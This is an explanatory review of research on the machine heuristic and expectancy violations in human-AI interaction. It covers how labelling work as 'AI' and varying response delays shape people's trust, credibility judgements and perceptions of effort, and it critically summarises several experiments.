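# The Machine Heuristic: How Experience with AI Shapes Expectations of Machine-like Speed and Behaviour

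## What the machine heuristic and expectancy violation are

The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut by which people attribute stereotyped machine qualities, such as accuracy, efficiency, impartiality or rigidity, to whatever they believe a machine has done. Researchers in communication, psychology and human-computer interaction use it to explain how people judge work they attribute to a computer. People also have expectations about how a machine behaves while it works, including how quickly it replies. Response time, or latency, is the delay between a user's message and the start of the system's reply.

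Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot whether a parcel will arrive by Friday, and the chatbot pauses for three seconds before answering correctly. The customer may take the pause as a sign of a slow or faulty program, may feel that it makes the exchange more like a chat with a shop assistant, or may not notice it. The machine heuristic, social response theory and expectancy violations theory come from separate lines of research and lead to different predictions about how the customer will react.

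### The machine heuristic

In psychology, a heuristic is a rule of thumb that lets someone reach a judgement without working through the evidence. People learn these rules from experience and from films and news. Banks describes the process as a chain of "if, then, therefore" in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, a paper on human-robot interaction. For example, if a robot has round eyes, then it is friendly, and therefore it is safe to approach. The heuristic is the middle step. Using it saves effort and is often good enough, but the person has learned only the shape of this robot's eyes.

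In *The MAIN Model*, Sundar (2008) lists the machine heuristic among many such rules. The model describes how people decide whether to believe what they find in digital media. Its name stands for modality (text, sound or pictures), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Sundar treats these as affordances, or capabilities that a medium offers its users. An affordance conveys a cue, the cue triggers a heuristic, and the heuristic produces an estimate of quality, which shapes credibility. For example, live chat on a shopping site may bring to mind the rule that good service means good information, leading the visitor to believe the site a little more.

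Sundar classed the machine heuristic under agency. He reasoned that readers who think a machine selected a news story will infer that the selection was objective and free of ideological bias. An interface that looks like a machine should strengthen this inference, and one with a human face should weaken it.

This brief first version mentioned objectivity, randomness and "other mechanical characteristics", but not speed. Sundar discussed speed elsewhere in the model, under interactivity. He proposed that users feel a sense of flow when the system responds as they expect, and judge the system less favourably when that flow is broken. So the machine heuristic of 2008 makes no direct prediction about a three-second pause, and deriving one requires later versions of the idea.

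People also do not use the shortcut every time they deal with a machine. Sundar took three conditions for its use from earlier work in social psychology. The cue has to be available when the person makes the judgement, the rule has to come easily to mind, and the rule has to be relevant to that judgement. In the parcel example, the words "virtual assistant" at the top of the chat window are a source cue, a sign of whether a human or a machine is producing the messages. A customer who often thinks of computers as good record-keepers will recall the rule easily, and the rule is relevant to a delivery date. It is less relevant to a complaint about a ruined birthday present. People can apply a heuristic knowingly, and it can guide careful reasoning as well as replace it.

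The concept is now broader. *Machine heuristic* (2024), a paper from Pennsylvania State University, traces it to a long-standing assumption that machines perform better than people, and defines it as a shortcut that individuals apply to automated systems. The paper also presents a scale for measuring the heuristic and identifies six sets of labels that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. "Efficient" is related to speed, since a machine that keeps people waiting is hard to call efficient, but a machine can also be efficient in its use of money or labour and still be slow to reply.

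*Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI* (2024), a study of content moderation (the policing of what users post online), separates a positive from a negative machine heuristic and treats people as differing in which one they use. The negative heuristic is the assumption that machines are rigid, unfeeling or blind to nuance. In the National Communication Association's *Exploring How Americans Think about AI* (2024), the communication scholar Cameron Piercy says that people generally expect machines to be objective, unbiased and predictable, but worse at tasks that call for subjective judgement.

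### Social response theory

Social response theory, also known as "computers are social actors", starts from the observation that people are often polite to computers. Its central claim is that people apply the social rules of human interaction to computers. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, stress that people can behave as if a computer deserved human treatment while knowing that it does not. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, wrote that individuals "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers". "Mindlessly" here means following a familiar routine without asking whether it suits the occasion.

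Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) review the original explanation for this in *Building a Stronger CASA*. It holds that the human brain evolved no mechanism for automatically telling a mediated imitation of a person from the real thing. A device with social characteristics therefore triggers a social script, a remembered sequence of what normally happens in a given kind of encounter, such as ordering a drink at a bar. This happens only if the device gives enough social cues and people see it as a source of communication rather than a channel for other people's messages. A stapler with plastic eyes glued to it has a human-like feature, but nobody regards it as a source. The shop's chatbot writes in sentences, takes turns and gives its own answers, so it plausibly meets both conditions.

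Gambino and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how many cues are "enough." This is a weakness in the theory because, when people fail to treat a device socially, a defender can always reply that it had too few cues.

The script for a text chat with a person includes waiting while the other person reads the message, thinks, and types. A chatbot that takes three seconds to reply comes closer to this script than one that replies instantly, so according to the theory it should create more social presence. Social presence is the feeling of being in contact with someone warm and sociable during a mediated exchange.

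Gambino and colleagues propose an amendment that could reverse this prediction. Since the 1990s people have had much practice with talking devices, and they may have developed separate scripts for them, which they follow just as mindlessly as the scripts they use with each other. If a customer's script for chatbots has the answer appearing at once, a pause seems odd rather than human. Lombard and Xu, in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, revise the theory differently. They allow for mindful as well as mindless anthropomorphism (the attribution of human qualities to things), so someone might also treat a chatbot as a social partner while fully aware of doing so.

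Social response theory and the machine heuristic can both be right if, as Sundar suggested, people switch between treating a chatbot as a person and judging it as a machine. Human-like cues such as a voice or a personality bring out a social presence heuristic, machine-like cues bring out the machine heuristic, and the two may "toggle". Which one helps credibility depends on the content. The machine heuristic helps when the task is to select news objectively, and social presence may help when the subject is emotional.

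The customer may therefore compare the pause with their existing idea of machines, or the pause may be one of the cues that determine whether they think of a machine in the first place.

### Expectancy violations theory

Judee Burgoon developed expectancy violations theory in the 1970s to explain what happens when people stand closer together or further apart than normal in conversation. Burgoon (1978) argued in *A Communication Model of Personal Space Violations* that the result depends on who breaks the norm. Scholars later applied the theory to other nonverbal behaviour, friendships, romantic relationships and the workplace.

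Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues (2016), in *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory to Communication*, extended the theory to embodied agents, computer characters with a visible face or body. Drawing on social response theory, they argued that users treat such agents as social actors and will therefore have similar expectations of them as of people. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, apply the theory to generative AI. They note that product claims, media reports, interface design and earlier use all shape what people expect of a system before they see it perform.

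The theory describes a sequence, which runs as follows for the customer and the parcel.

1. The customer has an expectation about how the chatbot will behave. In EBSCO's *Expectancy Violations Theory*, an overview of the field, Stephanie Smith explains that an expectation is what people predict, which may differ from what they want. It draws on the setting, on the relationship between the parties and on the characteristics of the other party.
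2. The chatbot's behaviour departs from the expectation. This is the violation. Behaviour that matches an expectation goes largely unnoticed, so if the customer expected to wait about three seconds, nothing further happens.
3. The departure draws the customer's attention. For a moment the customer is thinking about the chatbot and no longer about the parcel.
4. The customer interprets the pause. Perhaps the program is looking up the order, perhaps the connection is poor, or perhaps a member of staff has taken over and is typing.
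5. The customer evaluates it as better or worse than what was expected. Researchers call this the violation valence.
6. The customer's judgement of the chatbot changes. A welcome surprise should leave it in higher regard than good behaviour that the customer had expected anyway, and an unwelcome surprise should do more damage than bad behaviour that the customer had seen coming.

The last step implies, contrary to common sense, that breaking someone's expectations can be a better strategy than conforming to them. First Look's *Expectancy Violations Theory*, from the companion site to a communication textbook, states this directly.

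### Why the same surprise helps one actor and harms another

Whether the strategy works depends partly on communicator reward valence, which is how much people feel they gain from dealing with the actor. Expertise, status, power and good looks raise it. Burgoon's model predicts better results when a rewarding person breaks an expectation than when an unrewarding person does.

The fourth step explains why. Some violations, such as Smith's example of a punch in the face, need no interpretation, but an unexpected touch could signal attraction, dominance or assault. When an act is ambiguous, people look for other clues, and an obvious one is what they already think of the actor. A three-second pause is also ambiguous. The customer may assume that the chatbot is checking carefully if it has solved their last three problems, or that it is stuck if it has already misread the order number twice.

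This protection has limits. According to A First Look, Burgoon holds that, other things being equal, the nature of the violation matters more than the standing of whoever committed it, though standing may matter a great deal when it is exceptionally good or bad. A good reputation can even make things worse. In the scheme that EBSCO reproduces from Burgoon's 1978 paper, a negative message is punishing when it comes from a well-regarded source but not when it comes from a poorly regarded one. So if the pause ended in an error message, a chatbot the customer respected might lose more than one the customer had already dismissed.

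Chatbots do not have status or good looks in the ordinary sense, so researchers have to say what takes their place. For Liu and Zhang, perceived competence can, and labelling a system as a professional medical model adds to it. The positive machine heuristic might also take their place, in which case the stereotype could both make a delay more surprising and make it easier to forgive. A customer who thinks of machines as efficient is more likely to be surprised by the delay, but will often think of them as expert too, which is a reason to forgive it.

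### Three predictions for one pause

The machine heuristic, in its recent form, suggests that customers will judge the chatbot less favourably because of the pause. People expect machines to be efficient, and a delivery date is simple to look up, so a delay points to a fault or poor design. But this prediction is not firm, because people also describe machines as "complex", and a customer who has that quality in mind could interpret the three-second pause as the time needed for a difficult calculation.

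Social response theory, in its original form, predicts the opposite. The pause resembles the time a person would need to reply, so the chatbot should seem more human and the exchange warmer.

According to expectancy violations theory, the effect depends on what the customer is used to. Someone who has only messaged people will find a three-second delay unremarkable and might be startled by an instant reply. A customer who uses shop chatbots every week and has always had immediate answers will notice the delay and wonder about it. One who is used to AI systems that take half a minute to reply may be pleasantly surprised. Experiments have begun to confirm a difference between novices and experienced users.

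This flexibility makes expectancy violations theory harder to test. The first two ideas, at least in their simple forms, predict a direction, so a result can count against them. Expectancy violations theory predicts a direction only once the user's expectation is known. A researcher who records only the reaction and infers the expectation from it can make the theory fit any result. A fair test needs a separate measure of the expectation, or a reasonable stand-in such as prior experience with AI systems. Tests of the machine heuristic also need a separate measure of the stereotype, because a person who dislikes slow chatbots may simply dislike waiting, rather than hold a stereotype that machines are fast.

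In statistical terms, the machine heuristic can be either a moderator or a mediator. A moderator changes the size or direction of another variable's effect. Prior experience would be a moderator if the pause made the chatbot seem warmer to newcomers and colder to regular users. A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another. Social presence would be a mediator if the pause made the chatbot feel more sociable and that feeling made the customer more willing to use it again. In the chain that Banks describes, a heuristic is a mediator because it comes between the cue and the judgement. But people differ in how firmly they believe the stereotype, and a researcher who measures that belief in advance can treat it as a moderator of the pause's effect.

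## How the label 'AI' changes a judgement, and how this is measured

Researchers usually study the machine heuristic by keeping the work the same and changing what people believe about its source. Everyone reads the same article or uses the same booking service, but some participants are told that a person is behind it and others that a machine is. Almost all of this research concerns the stereotype of machines and its effect on trust, credibility and perceived quality. Researchers have seldom measured response time, so these studies offer little evidence about it.

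### From the label to the judgement

In Sundar's model, a person notices a source cue, the cue activates a belief about machines, and the belief influences their judgement. For example, the byline "written by an algorithm" may activate a reader's belief that machines have no political opinions, and so make a news story seem more balanced.

The process can break down at any of these steps. A reader may overlook the byline, although *Label Effects* (2026) reports eye-tracking evidence that people look at source labels and rely on them heavily when deciding how far to trust a text. Readers may also soon forget the label. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) gave 101 people a memory task to see whether they spontaneously sorted content by who or what had written it. Participants were poor at recalling which content came from AI and which from a human. People may use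 a label while it is in front of them and then forget it, which would be consistent with both findings and would fit Sundar's condition that the cue has to be available at the moment of judgement.

A reader may notice the byline without thinking of any belief about machines, so it helps to separate how strongly someone holds the belief in general from how far a particular interface brings it to mind. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this effect of the interface in *When an AI Says It Is False*. They showed 291 American adults fact-checks from a human or an AI source and found that trust depended on how far the interface had triggered the positive machine heuristic.

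Finally, an active belief may make no difference if the reader has better evidence. An obvious factual error in the first line will probably outweigh any assumption that machines are accurate.

### Why a difference between labels is not enough

Bellur and Sundar (2014) point out in *How Can We Tell When a Heuristic Has Been Used?* that researchers often infer the use of a heuristic from the design of the experiment, without measuring it directly. For example, readers might find a story more credible when its byline names an algorithm. This alone doesn't show that they used the machine heuristic, because a label can change a judgement in other ways.

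An "AI" label may change what people think happened when something was made. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* traces readers' distrust of such headlines, including true and human-written ones, to an assumption that AI did all the work. To test this explanation, the researchers gave some participants one of three definitions of "AI-generated", in which AI had polished the text, written a first draft, or chosen the topic and written the whole article. A reader who distrusts a headline because no editor seems to have checked it is drawing a conclusion about the newsroom, which is different from assuming that machines are rigid or unfeeling.

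The label "AI" may also change judgements through ordinary source credibility. *Human or machine?*, a paper on how people correct translations, describes an older theory in which people judge any source by its expertise and trustworthiness. A source that seems to lack either becomes a "discounting cue", and people rate the message lower whatever its content. The theory also applies to tabloid newspapers and car dealers, so it could explain the label's effect without a special stereotype of machines.

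The difference may also come from the human label. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Belief in the theory fell by about six percentage points more among participants who thought their partner was human, and they also rated their partner as more neutral. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the AI seemed unusually biased or the three human characters seemed unusually fair. They also slowed the exchange in the human condition to make the deception convincing, so the two groups differed in waiting time as well as in label.

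### Comparing believers with non-believers

A stronger test starts from the idea that a label which works by activating a belief should matter most to people who hold that belief. Researchers therefore measure the belief and check whether it moderates the effect of the label. In its simplest form the analysis fits this equation:

judgement = a + (b × label) + (c × belief) + (d × label × belief)

Here the label is 0 for a human and 1 for a machine. The number b is the effect of the machine label on someone whose belief score is zero, and c is the effect of belief on judgements of the human's work. The number d is how much the effect of the label grows with each extra point of belief. If people are using the positive machine heuristic, d should be above zero, but the average difference in judgement between the labels can be positive, negative or zero.

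Sundar and Kim (2019) gave an early demonstration in *Machine heuristic*. They recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants used a chat agent, either human or machine, to find and buy a plane ticket. After returning the flight information, the agent asked for their credit card details. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, participants then reported whether they intended to provide the details, and the researchers measured their trust in machines with five statements.

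On average, participants were more willing to give the details to the machine. People with a stronger prior belief that machines are secure and trustworthy were more willing than others to disclose to the machine, but the two groups did not differ in their willingness to disclose to the human. This counts against the explanation that believers are careless with their card details, since careless people would have given them to either agent. People who did not hold the belief were equally willing to disclose to the human and the machine.

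Participants in the experiment only stated an intention, which is easier than giving a real card number. A sample of 160 is also small for comparing a difference in one group with a difference in another. And the experiment studied a belief about security, so the result does not show that people expect machines to be fast.

Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, found a similar pattern in news. They had 477 people read a short article for or against gender-neutral language in German. A person had written both versions, but half the readers saw a byline crediting a news algorithm. Readers rated how accurate, authentic and believable the article was, then said how far they agreed that work done by a machine is objective, error-free, unbiased and accurate. The main analysis covered the 394 readers who had an opinion on the topic.

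Overall, readers rated the two bylines about the same, but the effect of the byline depended on belief. The results give b = −0.95, c = 0.10 and d = 0.22 in the equation above, with belief and credibility both measured on seven-point scales. For a reader at the bottom of the belief scale, the AI byline lowered credibility by about 0.7 points. For a reader at the top, it raised credibility by about 0.6 points. The AI byline had no estimated effect at a belief score of about 4.3, slightly above the average of 3.8.

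After taking belief into account, Wischnewski and Krämer also concluded that readers trusted the human author more. The figures do not support this well, because the coefficient behind the claim describes a reader with a belief score of zero, and the scale starts at one. For a reader with an average score, the human author's advantage was only about a tenth of a point.

Another of their results does not fit the heuristic. An AI byline reduced trust in articles that readers agreed with, and belief in the machine heuristic did not explain this reduction. The byline made no difference to how readers judged articles they disagreed with, though it should have made those articles more acceptable if people think machines are unbiased.

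Later work provides some further support for the 2019 finding that belief changes the effect of the label, but it has not reliably reproduced the average preference for the machine. Wischnewski and Krämer found no overall difference, Ballot and colleagues found a preference for the human, and Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, found that source labels no longer shift judgements overall. However, these studies involved different tasks, and people may trust a machine with a credit card number but not with an argument about vaccines.

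### A scale for the stereotype

The test depends on a good measure of belief, and for years researchers often put together their own. *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022), a study of video recommendations, used three statements: machines are more objective than humans, they make better ethical decisions, and their decisions do not harm others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of items, was 0.56. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7, and the four items that Wischnewski and Krämer used reached about 0.8. The low figure is unsurprising, since someone can easily think that machines are objective but bad at ethical decisions. An inconsistent measure like this can hide a real effect of belief.

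Yang and Sundar used three surveys to develop a more systematic scale in the 2024 *Machine heuristic* paper. They first asked 270 people open-ended questions, and wrote items based on the answers and on their own definition of the concept. They then gave the items to 448 people and used exploratory factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to answer similarly. Finally, they surveyed another 411 people and used confirmatory factor analysis to check whether the same grouping fitted the new answers.

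The result has two parts that work differently. Seven items measure how strongly a person holds the machine heuristic. These items are reflective, meaning the belief is supposed to cause the answers, much as a fever raises the reading on any thermometer. A strong believer should tend to agree with all seven, and a researcher could drop one without changing what the scale measures.

The six sets of descriptors (expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex) are formative, meaning that together they make up a person's picture of machines. A student's workload is similarly made up of lectures, essays and perhaps a paid job. These need not rise and fall together, but leaving one out would change what "workload" means. In the same way, a person can think of machines as very fair and very rigid, or as neither. Consistency between the six sets is not a sign of a good measure, so a statistic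 like Cronbach's alpha, which measures consistency, would be the wrong check.

So two people with the same score on the seven items can picture a machine quite differently. One might think mainly of expertise, and the other of efficiency. A researcher who uses only these items learns how strong the belief is, but not which quality a person will expect in a given situation.

The machine heuristic scale barely covers speed, if at all. Only "efficient" comes close, and other researchers have grouped that word with competence. HRI Scale Database's *Partner Models for Speech* (2025) describes a 23-item questionnaire about how people picture a conversation partner, including a machine. It groups "efficient/inefficient" with pairs such as "competent/incompetent", "reliable/uncertain" and "precise/vague", and that group has no pair for fast and slow. Wischnewski and Krämer's four statements do not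 include speed either. So a high score on a machine heuristic scale is not evidence that someone expects a chatbot to reply at once. Asking people how many seconds they expect to wait would be a more direct measure.

### Who holds the positive form and who the negative

Content moderation is useful for studying both forms of the heuristic because it requires consistency and a feel for language. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, assigned 676 people to one of 18 conditions. Participants saw a social media post and a decision about whether to flag it as hate speech or as a sign of suicidal thoughts. They were told that an AI, a human or both had made the decision. The researchers also varied how much of the process participants could see and whether they could contribute to it.

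Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* reports that, on average, participants trusted the AI as much as the human. They trusted the AI more when it made them think of accuracy and objectivity, and less when it made them think of a machine's inability to judge nuances of language. These opposite reactions cancel out in the average if they are about equally common. Researchers therefore cannot conclude that people ignored the label when average trust is equal, or that they used the heuristic when it differs.

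In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI*, Molina and Sundar found that people who distrust other people tended to apply the positive form of the machine heuristic. Political conservatives were also more likely to trust AI moderation, which the researchers think may stem from distrust of mainstream media and social media companies. According to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, "power users", people with a lot of experience of information technology, trusted AI moderators less because they believed that machines cannot detect nuances of human language. Fear of AI also helped to predict which form a person would apply.

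The two papers describe the same task and the same number of participants, so they probably draw on one sample and should count as one piece of evidence. Participants answered the questionnaire about personal traits after the moderation task, so the task could have influenced some answers. "Power usage" measures experience with technology in general, not how often someone had used AI or whether using it had changed their mind.

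The same person can hold both forms of the heuristic, believing that a machine will apply a rule accurately and also that it will miss a joke, so these results do not divide people into those who like machines and those who do not. Which belief comes to mind may depend on the task.

### When the belief gets stronger and the judgement gets worse

Bellur and Sundar recommended that researchers both manipulate and measure a heuristic, then analyse the data with moderated mediation. This method tests whether a cue activates a belief, whether the belief changes the judgement, and whether either link is stronger in some people than in others.

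In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026), 480 participants read corrections of health or social misinformation attributed to a human, an AI, or a human and an AI working together. Both labels that mentioned AI evoked a stronger machine heuristic than the human label did, but participants rated the AI's fact-checks lower in quality and had more negative attitudes towards them. The machine heuristic mediated the effects of the AI label on both outcomes. How much participants liked algorithms in general affected both how strongly the AI label evoked the heuristic and how the heuristic related to perceived quality.

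This does not fit easily with the simple version of the theory, in which thinking of machines as accurate makes their work seem better. The collaboration label also evoked a stronger machine heuristic, but it raised perceived quality. Perhaps participants liked what they associated with the machine but marked the AI down because no human was involved. If so, the AI label would affect judgements through both the stereotype and ordinary doubts about the source.

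The conspiracy debate showed a similar split. Among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, those with a stronger machine heuristic saw it as more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and changed their minds more (0.33). Yet participants as a whole saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human. Ballot and colleagues did not measure the heuristic in the human condition, so they could not test whether the label mattered more to people with a stronger heuristic. These correlations within one condition are weaker evidence than the pattern in the airline experiment, because people who agree with an AI may then report a higher opinion of AI.

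### What an 'AI' label does to expected performance

One experiment comes closer to the question of speed, though it concerned the user's speed. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse in three conditions. They described the mouse as standard in one, said that "predictive AI" was correcting the cursor's movements in another, and said in the third that an AI was adjusting the mouse to signals from a sensor under the student's left hand. The mouse worked the same way throughout, and no student suspected the deception.

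The researchers based the task on Fitts' law, which predicts how long it takes to reach a target. A movement's difficulty is log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width, so smaller or more distant targets are harder to reach. Dividing difficulty by movement time gives throughput, a combined measure of speed and accuracy in bits per second. For their final figures, the researchers adjusted the width to reflect where people actually clicked. Each student made 225 clicks in each condition.

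| Description of the mouse | Expected performance (1–7) | Throughput (bits per second) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.61 | 5.54 | 9.00% |
| "Predictive AI" | 5.57 | 5.57 | 8.21% |
| "AI with biosensor" | 5.64 | 5.60 | 8.97% |

Students expected to do much better with the supposed AI, but their throughput and error rates hardly changed. Their ratings of workload and usability did not reliably improve either. In interviews, though, some still described the "predictive AI" mouse as "smoother" or "faster" after more than two hundred clicks, even though it was no faster.

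The study does not show where this belief came from. The researchers did not measure the machine heuristic, and they told students that the predictive AI accelerated long cursor movements, so some students may simply have believed the description. Students also rated their expectations of each version of the mouse in comparison with the others, which probably encouraged higher ratings for the versions that sounded improved. With 28 participants, the experiment could have missed a small change in actual performance.

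### Is it a shortcut or an attitude?

A critic might accept these results and still object to the word "heuristic". Agreeing that machines do unbiased work expresses an attitude, and people with a good opinion of machines will naturally think better of work by a machine. This alone could produce the pattern that Sundar and Kim found, without anyone taking a mental shortcut.

The objection is stronger for some measures. One item Ballot and colleagues used was "AI is better than humans at discussing my beliefs", which is very close to a judgement of the conversation participants had just had. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that people may have given the AI lower scores because it had argued against beliefs they cared about. Wischnewski and Krämer also asked about belief after people had read the article.

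The best reply comes from Bellur and Sundar's method, which activates the heuristic as well as measuring it. This lets researchers separate the heuristic from a general attitude. For example, they could remind a random half of the participants that machines have no political opinions before anyone sees the byline. Both halves would have the same attitudes on average, so if the byline had a larger effect on the people who received the reminder, the explanation would have to involve what they were thinking about.

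The results on content moderation are also hard to explain by a general attitude toward machines. Experienced users of information technology are unlikely to dislike machines in general, but they trusted AI moderators less, for a reason specific to the task.

People's own accounts also provide some evidence. In the interviews reported in *When the source is a bot*, about a dozen people gave reasons for trusting Microsoft's Bing Chat that the researchers classed as the machine heuristic. One said, "This technology knows everything. What do I know compared to it?" Another had never thought of opening the chatbot's sources, as one would expect from someone taking a shortcut. The researchers did not see the same reasoning when participants used Google, where they scrolled through the results and chose between them. But people gave these reasons when asked, and they may not be the ones that guided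 them at the time.

The experiments support the claim that some people apply a general belief about machines to a particular piece of work, but they don't show that people do this to save effort. Ballot and colleagues cite a theory by Lee in which attention to the source as well as the message is a sign of more careful thinking, a possibility that Sundar's original model also allows. To test whether people use the label to save effort, researchers would need to vary how much time and attention people can give. If the label matters more when people are hurried or distracted, they are probably using it to save effort, but if it matters just as much when they have plenty of time and care about the answer, they are treating it as evidence.

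## Why slowness counts against an algorithm but in favour of a person

Experiments with labels vary who did the work but usually leave out how long it took, which is also a cue. When people can't easily judge the quality of something, they often judge it by the effort that seems to have gone into it, and the hours someone spent are an obvious sign of effort. This habit, called the effort heuristic, differs from the machine heuristic because it applies to any maker. Psychologists first studied it in judgements of other people's work.

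In 2004, Justin Kruger and three colleagues asked people to judge two paintings by the same artist. Half the participants heard that the artist had spent 4 hours on the first painting and 18 hours on the second, and the other half heard the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) gives these times, but other summaries give 26 hours for the slower painting and 18 hours for a poem in another of Kruger's experiments.

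Self-described art experts relied on the hours spent on a work as much as novices did. In a further experiment, people rated pictures of medieval armour, and the blacksmith's hours affected their ratings more when the picture was blurred. People seem to rely more on effort when they can't see the work clearly.

The rule is often sensible. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a 2025 review, notes that paintings and books that take a long time usually do turn out better, although inspiration sometimes produces a good result quickly. The evidence that people use this heuristic is not entirely consistent. *The effort heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Kruger's work, by Ziano and colleagues in 2023. They reproduced the result for paintings but not for the poem, and a revised second attempt with the poem gave mixed results.

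The heuristic also depends on what people believe about the task. *Of great art and untalented artists* (Cho and Schwarz, 2008) exposed some participants to the idea that good art takes effort and others to the idea that it takes talent. Only the first group inferred quality from effort. So if people believe that a task takes effort for a person but not for a machine, the same delay could improve their opinion of the person but not of the machine.

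### Slow colleagues and slow algorithms

Efendić and colleagues tested this in seven studies with 1,928 people, before today's chatbots existed. Their "algorithm" was a statistical forecasting tool that produced a prediction and did not converse. They studied response time and did not measure the machine heuristic, although they asked some participants how hard they thought the task was for a machine.

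Earlier research suggested that people may interpret a delay as a sign of doubt or of effort. In an experiment by Critcher and colleagues, participants read about two men who each found a wallet full of cash and kept it. They judged the man who took longer to decide as less dishonest, apparently because the delay suggested a struggle with his conscience. People seem more likely to infer effort when the task is hard and the answer can be right or wrong. Efendić and colleagues expected people to admire an adviser who thought as much as the task required. They therefore predicted that slowness would count in favour of a human forecaster but against an algorithm, because people would see forecasting as hard for the person and easy for the algorithm.

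In Study 1, 304 people imagined working as university admissions officers who had to predict how well applicants would do. In Study 2, 302 people imagined forecasting sales for a consumer goods company. The organisation's rules required them to consult either a colleague or an algorithm named StatCast, depending on the condition. Each participant read six cases. The prediction came quickly in three of them (for example, "immediately") and slowly in the other three (for example, "after a long pause"). Participants rated the accuracy of each prediction and later said how likely they would be to use fast and slow predictions as their own.

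In both studies, participants rated a colleague's predictions as more accurate when they came slowly, and StatCast's as more accurate when they came quickly. Their willingness to use the predictions followed the same pattern. Efendić and colleagues describe the ratings of slow algorithms as "much lower", but the effects were small, with Cohen's dz values of 0.11 and 0.14. On this standardised scale, researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

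Participants in these studies read that a prediction had come quickly or slowly, but they never had to wait for one themselves. The studies therefore measured what people infer from a delay and did not test how people experience it.

### Study 3

Study 3 tested the explanation. The 486 participants again imagined forecasting sales, each with advice from either a human colleague or StatCast. They also chose "easy" or "difficult" to complete the sentence "Predicting future sales is a task that is relatively ____" for a human or for an algorithm. Some did this before seeing any predictions and others afterwards, but the order did not affect their answers. For each prediction, they rated the adviser's effort from 1 to 7 and then the prediction's accuracy from −3 to 3, which the researchers converted to a scale from 1 to 7 for the analysis.

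About 81% of people asked about a human called the task difficult, while about 79% of those asked about an algorithm called it easy.

| Source of the prediction | Slow | Fast | Slow minus fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 4.85 | 3.34 | +1.51 |
| Algorithm | 4.69 | 4.91 | −0.22 |

As in the first two studies, slowness raised the rating of a human's prediction and lowered the rating of an algorithm's, but the effects differed greatly in size. The human's rating rose by 1.5 points and the algorithm's fell by 0.22, which are standardised effects of 0.85 and 0.14. The colleague who answered quickly received by far the lowest rating in the table. Participants rated the slow algorithm well above that colleague and almost level with the slow one. "Undermine", the verb in the paper's title, is a strong word for a loss of 0.22 points. A fairer summary would be that participants rated a person's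 forecast much lower when it was made quickly, while speed made little difference to how they rated an algorithm's.

The question's wording may have widened even these gaps. Participants rated accuracy "given your colleague's delayed response time" (with "algorithm" or a quick response substituted where relevant), which implies that response time should matter. Efendić and colleagues acknowledge this but report similar results in studies without the phrase.

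### Effort as a virtue only where the task seems hard

To see whether effort explained the pattern, Efendić and colleagues used a mediation analysis. If a delay affects perceived accuracy through perceived effort, it has to do so in two steps:

effect through effort = (effect of slowness on perceived effort) × (effect of perceived effort on perceived accuracy)

Participants thought that slow colleagues and slow algorithms had both worked harder than fast ones. They thought a colleague's prediction was more accurate when the colleague seemed to have put in more effort, and this accounted for the whole benefit of being slow. But the effort StatCast seemed to have put in didn't affect how good they thought its prediction was.

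Spending an hour on a task makes a person look conscientious if the task is difficult, like forecasting, but not if it is as simple as adding up a restaurant bill. Most participants apparently thought sales forecasting was similarly simple for a computer. The results also suggest that participants did not mainly take slowness as a sign of doubt, at least in forecasts. If they had, they should have preferred their colleague's quick predictions, because people generally prefer confident forecasts.

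This explains why a slow algorithm gains nothing, but not why its rating falls. Perceived effort had no relation to perceived accuracy for StatCast, so the effect through effort was roughly zero and the loss of 0.22 must have had another cause. Efendić and colleagues had thought that effort on an easy task might itself lower the rating, but their data did not show this. They suggest instead that people may have default assumptions about algorithms that make slowness look like a sign of "bugginess". This would be close to the stereotype that machines are efficient, since a delay would then suggest that this particular machine is not working properly. They left the idea for future research, which could test it by asking people whether they suspect a fault.

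The role of difficulty also needed a better test. Efendić and colleagues repeated the mediation analysis with perceived difficulty in place of the human or algorithmic source and got the same result. This adds little, because perceived difficulty and source overlapped so heavily. About four in five of those who rated an algorithm thought the task was easy, while a similar share of those who rated a human thought it was hard. Some other difference people see between humans and algorithms could have produced much the same result.

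### When the task is hard for the algorithm too

In Study 4, Efendić and colleagues therefore set the difficulty themselves. They ran two versions with 100 people each, one about students' success and the other about how long employees would be absent from work. The adviser had nine or ten valid pieces of information about the person in the easy cases and only one or two in the difficult cases.

For difficult cases, participants in both versions rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones. For easy cases, they rated slow predictions as less accurate in the version about students, but speed made no difference in the version about absence. Efendić and colleagues conclude that once difficulty is explicit, response time affects judgements of humans and algorithms similarly.

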